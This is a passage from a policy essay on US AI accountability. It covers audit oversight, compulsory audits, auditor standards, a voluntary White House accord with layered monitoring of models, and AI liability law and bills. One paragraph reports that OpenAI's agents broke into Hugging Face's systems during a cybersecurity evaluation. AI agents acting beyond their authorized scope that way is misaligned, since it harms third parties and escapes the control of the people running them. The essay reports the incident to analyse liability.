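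Goodman drew on the comments to list features of this system that AI policy might adopt. Oversight boards like the PCAOB could train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Public companies that build or use AI could assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the assessment. A federal regulator could oversee how AI standards are put into practice.

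The eight recommendations adopt less than this. They call for certifications, for regulators to recognize suitable ones, and for federal participation in setting them up. None of them calls for a body to inspect auditors' work after certification, so a certified AI auditor who did poor work might lose clients or face a lawsuit but would not face an inspection.

The comparison with finance also has limits. Accountants measure in money and have detailed rules on what counts as income or debt. AI auditors may have to judge discrimination, security and the risk of misuse in a single system, often without an agreed standard for any of them. An inspector could check whether an AI auditor followed a procedure, but would find it much harder to decide whether the conclusion was right.

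Financial audits and AI audits also have different audiences. Investors read audited accounts because their own money is at stake, and they can sell their shares if they dislike what they find. Companies want investors' capital, so they have a reason to produce credible accounts. Job applicants can't put pressure on the vendor of a hiring tool in this way, because they have no capital to withdraw.

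Finally, the SEC has leverage because companies need audited accounts to sell shares to the public. No federal agency has similar control over AI products in general. Annual assessments by public companies would miss privately held developers, however capable their models. Goodman judged the financial auditing system "relatively effective" but noted that it has critics. An oversight board for AI auditors would at first lack most of the conditions that make financial auditing effective.

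### Should audits be compulsory?

Audits would remain voluntary under the guidance recommendation, but NTIA's sixth recommendation would have agencies require them for high-risk systems as needed. Many companies and trade groups objected. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, another commenter, replied that audits cost little compared with developing a system, and even less compared with the technology's impact.

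Both can be right, depending on the developer. A $300,000 audit would add 0.3% to the cost of a $100 million model, but 15% to the cost of a $2 million hiring tool. A uniform requirement would therefore favor large companies. Protofect, another commenter, suggested tiered audits to reduce costs. Goodman also pointed to shared standards, which would save auditors from each developing their own, and to tools that let an auditor ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data.

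The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected more broadly. In *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, argued that businesses should spend money on AI developers and engineers, not on "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they are easier to adapt as AI changes.

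This is a good argument against writing test methods into law, but a weaker one against requiring audits, because a law can require an audit and leave the methods to a standards body, as securities law does with accounting. Practices under a voluntary framework can also change in ways the public may not want. For example, Meta was free to publish less about the training data for its second LLaMA model than for its first.

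NTIA conceded that requiring audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible, because there were too few capable auditors and agreed methods, so requirements might have to start later. But NTIA also expected requirements to make the audit market grow faster. If a law set a date some years ahead, firms could hire and train auditors knowing they would have customers.

New York City's experience supports only part of this. Its law did lead employers to commission bias audits, but one of the auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. A deadline can create demand for auditors without making them competent, so any delay would have to be long enough to set up quality control as well. Federal agencies have required audits on a smaller scale. The FTC has often ordered outside audits after data security or privacy cases, but only of companies it had already accused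 of wrongdoing.

### Standards and bills since 2024

The clearest progress on auditor qualifications is ISO/IEC 42006, which was still a draft when NTIA published its report and which ISO published in July 2025. It supplements ISO's general standard for certification bodies by setting requirements for those that audit and certify AI management systems (the policies and procedures by which an organization governs its AI). National accreditation bodies can check these auditors by assessing them against the standard. The certificates the auditors issue cover how an organization manages AI, but do not establish that a particular hiring tool is fair. Using the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

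The proposal in Congress closest to NTIA's recommendation is the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (VET AI) Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, reintroduced in July 2025. Under the bill, NIST would write guidelines for outside evaluators, and Capito's office describes these guidelines as voluntary. According to Congress.wiki's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, NIST would have a year to publish them, and they would cover harms, privacy, data quality, documentation and governance, much like NTIA's own list.

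The bill would have an advisory committee recommend who may audit. According to PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Secretary of Commerce would set up the committee of up to 20 members within 90 days of the guidelines, and it would have a year to recommend qualifications and accreditation rules. Its advice could arrive more than two years after the bill became law, and the committee would dissolve a year later. The bill gained two more sponsors in February 2026, but PolicyRisk lists no roll-call vote. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

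The number of other proposals has grown. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive action and industry plans. Some proposals call for audits of particular uses of AI. Others would have a single independent body test AI systems, have a government body approve them before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies.

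Several proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that would certify AI models or companies against set requirements. California's SB 813 would have let companies opt in to certification in return for some protection from liability. It did not pass the legislature in 2025, and its backers planned a revised version, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The certifier's independence is especially important under such an arrangement, because companies have a strong reason to look for the most lenient IVO, and an IVO that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient.

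Licensing is one safeguard, since a government can withdraw a license from an IVO that certifies too easily. On June 4, 2026, members of the House released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would require IVOs to be licensed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* required a legislative commission to study IVOs and, if it favored them, to consider whether a state agency could license them. The commission's report was due by November 1, 2026.

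The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law, which appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. The center also points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to know. Licensing auditors cannot fix that, because a qualified and independent auditor may still have only a poor test to use.

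### The White House Accord

The largest developers have meanwhile promised to hire auditors without a law requiring it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

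This arrangement resembles corporate financial control, including a board committee, but no public agency recognizes the standards or inspects the auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no legal duties, although laws might eventually follow, according to its text.

The accord also does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but her examples are good. A firm might help design a company's safety controls and then be hired to judge them, or it might accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. She wanted minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' own quality.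 She also argued that technical experts and professional auditors each lack skills the other has, so neither is automatically qualified to assess a whole system.

Another auditor made a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Auditors who want regulation are describing the problem Farley raised with NTIA in 2023, though they may also hope to keep rivals out.

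According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies agreed in early December that each would hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. Each company will set its own standards, which makes the audits closer to claim validation than to audits against the broader criteria NTIA wanted. The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, and the commitments remain voluntary.

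A government evaluator would not depend on developers' fees, but it can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns about the center's independence. If CAISSI found serious faults in a model from one of the six companies, its staff would be reporting them to the White House, which had negotiated the accord.

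## How liability law should apply to AI harms

NTIA's third recommendation asks federal agencies and stakeholders to advise on how current liability law should apply to AI and how to supplement it where needed. Liability is the only consequence in NTIA's accountability chain that injured people can initiate themselves. People harmed by the model of a company that signed the voluntary White House Accord cannot sue the company for breaking its promises under the Accord.

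In effect, NTIA left it to agencies to recommend how liability law should apply to AI harms. It proposed no liability rule of its own, although it did list what an audit should cover. Goodman called the operation of AI liability "largely beyond the scope" of the report and expected that, over time, courts would clarify responsibility as they decided cases, regulators would explain how existing laws apply, and Congress and the states would write new rules. To inform them, NTIA supported having the government convene legal experts and other stakeholders, including affected communities, but did not say who would host the meeting or when.

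### Fault and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, an injured person must prove that the defendant did something wrong, usually by failing to take reasonable care (negligence). Under strict liability, the person must prove that the defendant's activity or defective product caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. NTIA asked what role each should have in AI law.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects which systems companies release as well as who pays for the harm. Suppose a developer expects to earn $5 million from an AI agent that would probably cause outsiders $10 million of damage. A $2 million safeguard would cut the expected damage to $4 million. Under negligence, a court would probably find it careless to omit a safeguard that prevents $6 million of damage for $2 million. So the developer would buy the safeguard, keep $3 million, and leave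 outsiders to bear the remaining $4 million of damage. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay that $4 million, so it would lose $1 million by releasing the agent and would not release it.

Withholding the agent is the better outcome if it is worth only $5 million in total. But if users would gain another $3 million that the developer cannot charge them for, releasing it would bring society a net gain of $2 million, and strict liability would prevent the release. Much of the argument about innovation depends on how large such benefits are compared with the harms, and both are hard to estimate for a new technology.

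Negligence is also hard to apply to AI because a court must decide which precautions were reasonable while evaluators still disagree about methods. Strict liability avoids that question. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply it to frontier developers whose models cause catastrophic harm, on the ground that victims and deployers could neither absorb nor insure such losses. Developers might not be able to cover them either. A company worth $20 billion cannot pay a $200 billion judgment, so even strict liability deters the worst outcomes less than it should.

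### Who should pay along the value chain

Commenters disagreed about how to divide liability, and Anthropic and Salesforce each argued for a rule under which it would pay less. Anthropic warned NTIA that making developers "solely responsible for all potential harms" could hinder progress. Salesforce emphasized the responsibility of deployers. It said that it often sells general tools intended for low-risk uses, and that its customers decide how to use them and know what they have told the people affected.

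The disagreement was narrower than it looks, because other commenters mostly wanted liability to be shared as well. The Campaign for AI Safety favored joint responsibility for AI labs, providers and the organizations that use their systems. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organization, wanted liability to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. This is sensible but hard to apply without knowing what went wrong. In the invented hiring example, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the vendor failed to check its training data or the employer failed to check that the tool suited the job.

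Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full award from either the vendor or the employer, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and holds the vendor 70% responsible and the employer 30%. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant can still collect $100,000 from the vendor, which bears the loss of the employer's $30,000 share. If each owed only its own share, the applicant would get $70,000.

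In a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) combines joint and several liability with shares based on each company's contribution to the harm. The bill would also void contracts in which a frontier developer shifts its liability onto business customers. Otherwise, a large supplier could use its terms of sale to undo the statute's division of responsibility. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, which Goodman cited as a precedent, proposed a similar limit on software publishers with market power.

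Pearson (2026), a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes shielding end users from negligence claims because AI models are too complex and unpredictable for ordinary users to judge. The proposal is fair to users who follow the instructions, but it is harder to defend for a user who gives an agent access to other people's accounts and never checks on it.

### Whether existing law is enough

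NTIA also asked whether existing laws can deal with AI harms. Senator Dick Durbin told the agency that companies might use automation to escape laws that require proof of intent. The Center for Democracy & Technology said that civil rights and consumer laws apply to familiar kinds of organization, such as employers, and that an AI vendor can argue it is not one of them. The International Center for Law & Economics preferred to examine how AI interacts with each existing body of law before creating a new framework.

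These positions are compatible if the examination is quick. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that waiting has a drawback. It expected existing law to work well in some respects but to do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. Courts may be slow to fill such gaps because they can rule only on the cases before them.

When an AI system causes harm, a court could ignore the company's compliance with a standard, treat it as evidence of care, or accept it as a complete defense. A complete defense would be risky for AI because, as NTIA observed, technical standards often don't specify how much risk is acceptable. A vendor could measure its selection ratio as a standard prescribes, find a ratio of 0.60, and be immune from liability. If compliance were treated as evidence of care, the measurement would count in the vendor's favor, but the vendor could still be liable for the result.

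### The problem of proof

Liability rules do not help people who do not know they have a claim. Goodman wrote that people may struggle to prove that an AI system harmed them, or even to notice that it did. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that rejected applicants may also lack information about the training data, how the system works, and what happened to similar applicants.

US procedure makes this worse, because if the complaint contains too few facts, a judge may dismiss the case before the plaintiff can demand internal documents. Public disclosures and audits are therefore most valuable at the start of a case. An applicant can learn from a notice that a tool was involved, and an audit showing a ratio of 0.60 gives them reason to suspect discrimination.

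*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how little evidence a plaintiff may have. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge thought this timing supported his claim that software had made the decision. An applicant rejected the next afternoon would not have had this evidence.

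Better records can also help defendants. DLA Piper told NTIA that accountability measures reduce a company's potential liability by showing that it governed its systems diligently. The Association for Intelligent Information Management said insurers had long had AI that could assess images of car crashes but feared liability if someone contested its decisions. But a careless company gains from having no records of its conduct, so the law has to require some records or penalize their absence.

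### Auditors, researchers and safe harbors

NTIA raised the possibility of making auditors liable to the public, as well as to their clients, for faulty audits. An applicant who relied on a false assurance could then sue the auditor. This would partly offset the pressure to please a paying client. But The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, opposed transferring "absolute liability" to auditors, arguing that they cannot be presumed able to detect novel risks. It preferred liability shared among developers, deployers and auditors, and warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to evade liability.

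Holding auditors liable only for careless work would answer this objection better than holding them liable for every harm they miss. An auditor should be liable for inventing test scores, but not for missing an unknown danger after applying the best available method. Even this milder rule would make audits more expensive while qualified auditors are scarce, because auditors would need insurance.

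Researchers who test systems without being hired to do so need protection. Several commenters wanted a safe harbor for good-faith evaluation, meaning a rule that shields people who meet set conditions. Mozilla, for example, wanted outside auditors protected from retaliation when they publish unfavorable results. NTIA suggested that independent evaluation might need both liability for auditors and protection from liability for researchers in order to thrive. The case for protecting researchers is strong as long as the safe harbor covers only careful testing and does not excuse stealing data or damaging a system.

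Safe harbors for AI companies are much more contentious. Engine Advocacy, which represents startups, told NTIA that existing federal safe harbors for children's privacy and for health data breaches encourage companies to comply. Durbin opposed exempting companies from liability for harms their AI systems cause, and Global Partners Digital thought liability waivers were inappropriate. Goodman left the question open but suggested that certification could qualify a company for protection in appropriate cases. She also mentioned a safe harbor for companies that share safety information with each other. This kind of safe harbor would be easier to justify, because a law could protect sharing a report without excusing the harm the report describes.

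The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from civil suits when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish model cards and specifications. Developers would lose this protection for reckless or willful misconduct. A doctor can make better use of a tool when its limits are published, but even a doctor who has read the model card can't detect some errors. The bill would leave the doctor or the patient to bear the losses from those errors, although the developer was better placed to find them.

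### What the courts have settled

NTIA expected liability standards to emerge from the courts, and judges have made some progress. In July 2024, the judge in *Mobley* ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates. The ruling addresses the Center for Democracy & Technology's worry that vendors fall outside civil rights law. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

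In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, and his mother sued the developer and Google. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the chatbot app could count as a product and that her claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling matters because product liability law traditionally covers physical goods, and companies may claim constitutional protection for speech.

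The May 2025 *Garcia* ruling only allowed the case to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. The settlement left other judges without a binding precedent. Both cases support the Institute for Law & AI's prediction that courts would be slow.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law US courts often follow, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. NTIA wanted the government to bring together experts and affected communities. The project resembles the expert part of that plan, but it does not give affected communities a government forum, and its principles will not be legally binding.

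### What happened to the agencies' statements

Goodman cited a joint statement in which the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems. She also cited EEOC guidance on hiring software, but the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral practices that disadvantage a group and don't require proof of intent. The EEOC stopped pursuing such charges that September.

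Employers must still comply with civil rights law, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they use. But the applicant in the invented example, whose evidence is a ratio of 0.60, can no longer expect the EEOC to take up her case. She would have to sue on her own, so access to proof matters more than it did when NTIA published its report.

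### Proposals in Congress

The broadest bill on product liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. Deployers could be liable if they misused a system or modified it without authorization, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill makes developers primarily liable, roughly the reverse of what Salesforce wanted. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, so its approach is not new to Republicans.

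The party has nevertheless split over liability. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would allow negligence and strict liability claims, with joint and several liability where developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Two days later the White House published a framework for federal legislation. According to a summary in The Fulcrum, it says that developers should not be liable for third parties' misuse of their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, Manatt judged Blackburn's draft unlikely to advance as written but expected its themes, including liability, to return in narrower bills.

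Such bills gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and about 700 took part, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so responsibility did not have to be divided along the value chain. Intent was the difficulty, because hacking laws usually require it and perhaps no one at OpenAI had it. A legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order instead of damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

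At a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that consumer protection law and state tort law could already apply to AI harms. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he praised the common law's flexibility but said that without clearer legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law". Ohm wanted strict liability where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that victims could sue developers and deployers, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

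Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but the AI Agent Accountability Act he announced with Senator Chris Murphy requires fault. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's tests for liability. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face it if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

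Under this test, a victim of the Hugging Face break-in would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended it. The victim would still have to show which precautions were reasonable, which would require the kind of records and evaluations NTIA wanted. "Should have known" is also a low threshold for a crime. It is sensible for a civil claim but may be too harsh when executives could go to prison.

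In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Market pressure protects third parties least. A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

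Such an override could matter because states have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. Technology trade groups had called the bill premature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, so liability is not automatic.

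### The European Union's two directives

NTIA asked how European law might influence American liability rules. When NTIA published its report, the European Commission was proposing an AI Liability Directive that addressed the problem of proof. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

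Some of these ideas remain in the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Claimants with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination, so a European applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to rely on other laws.
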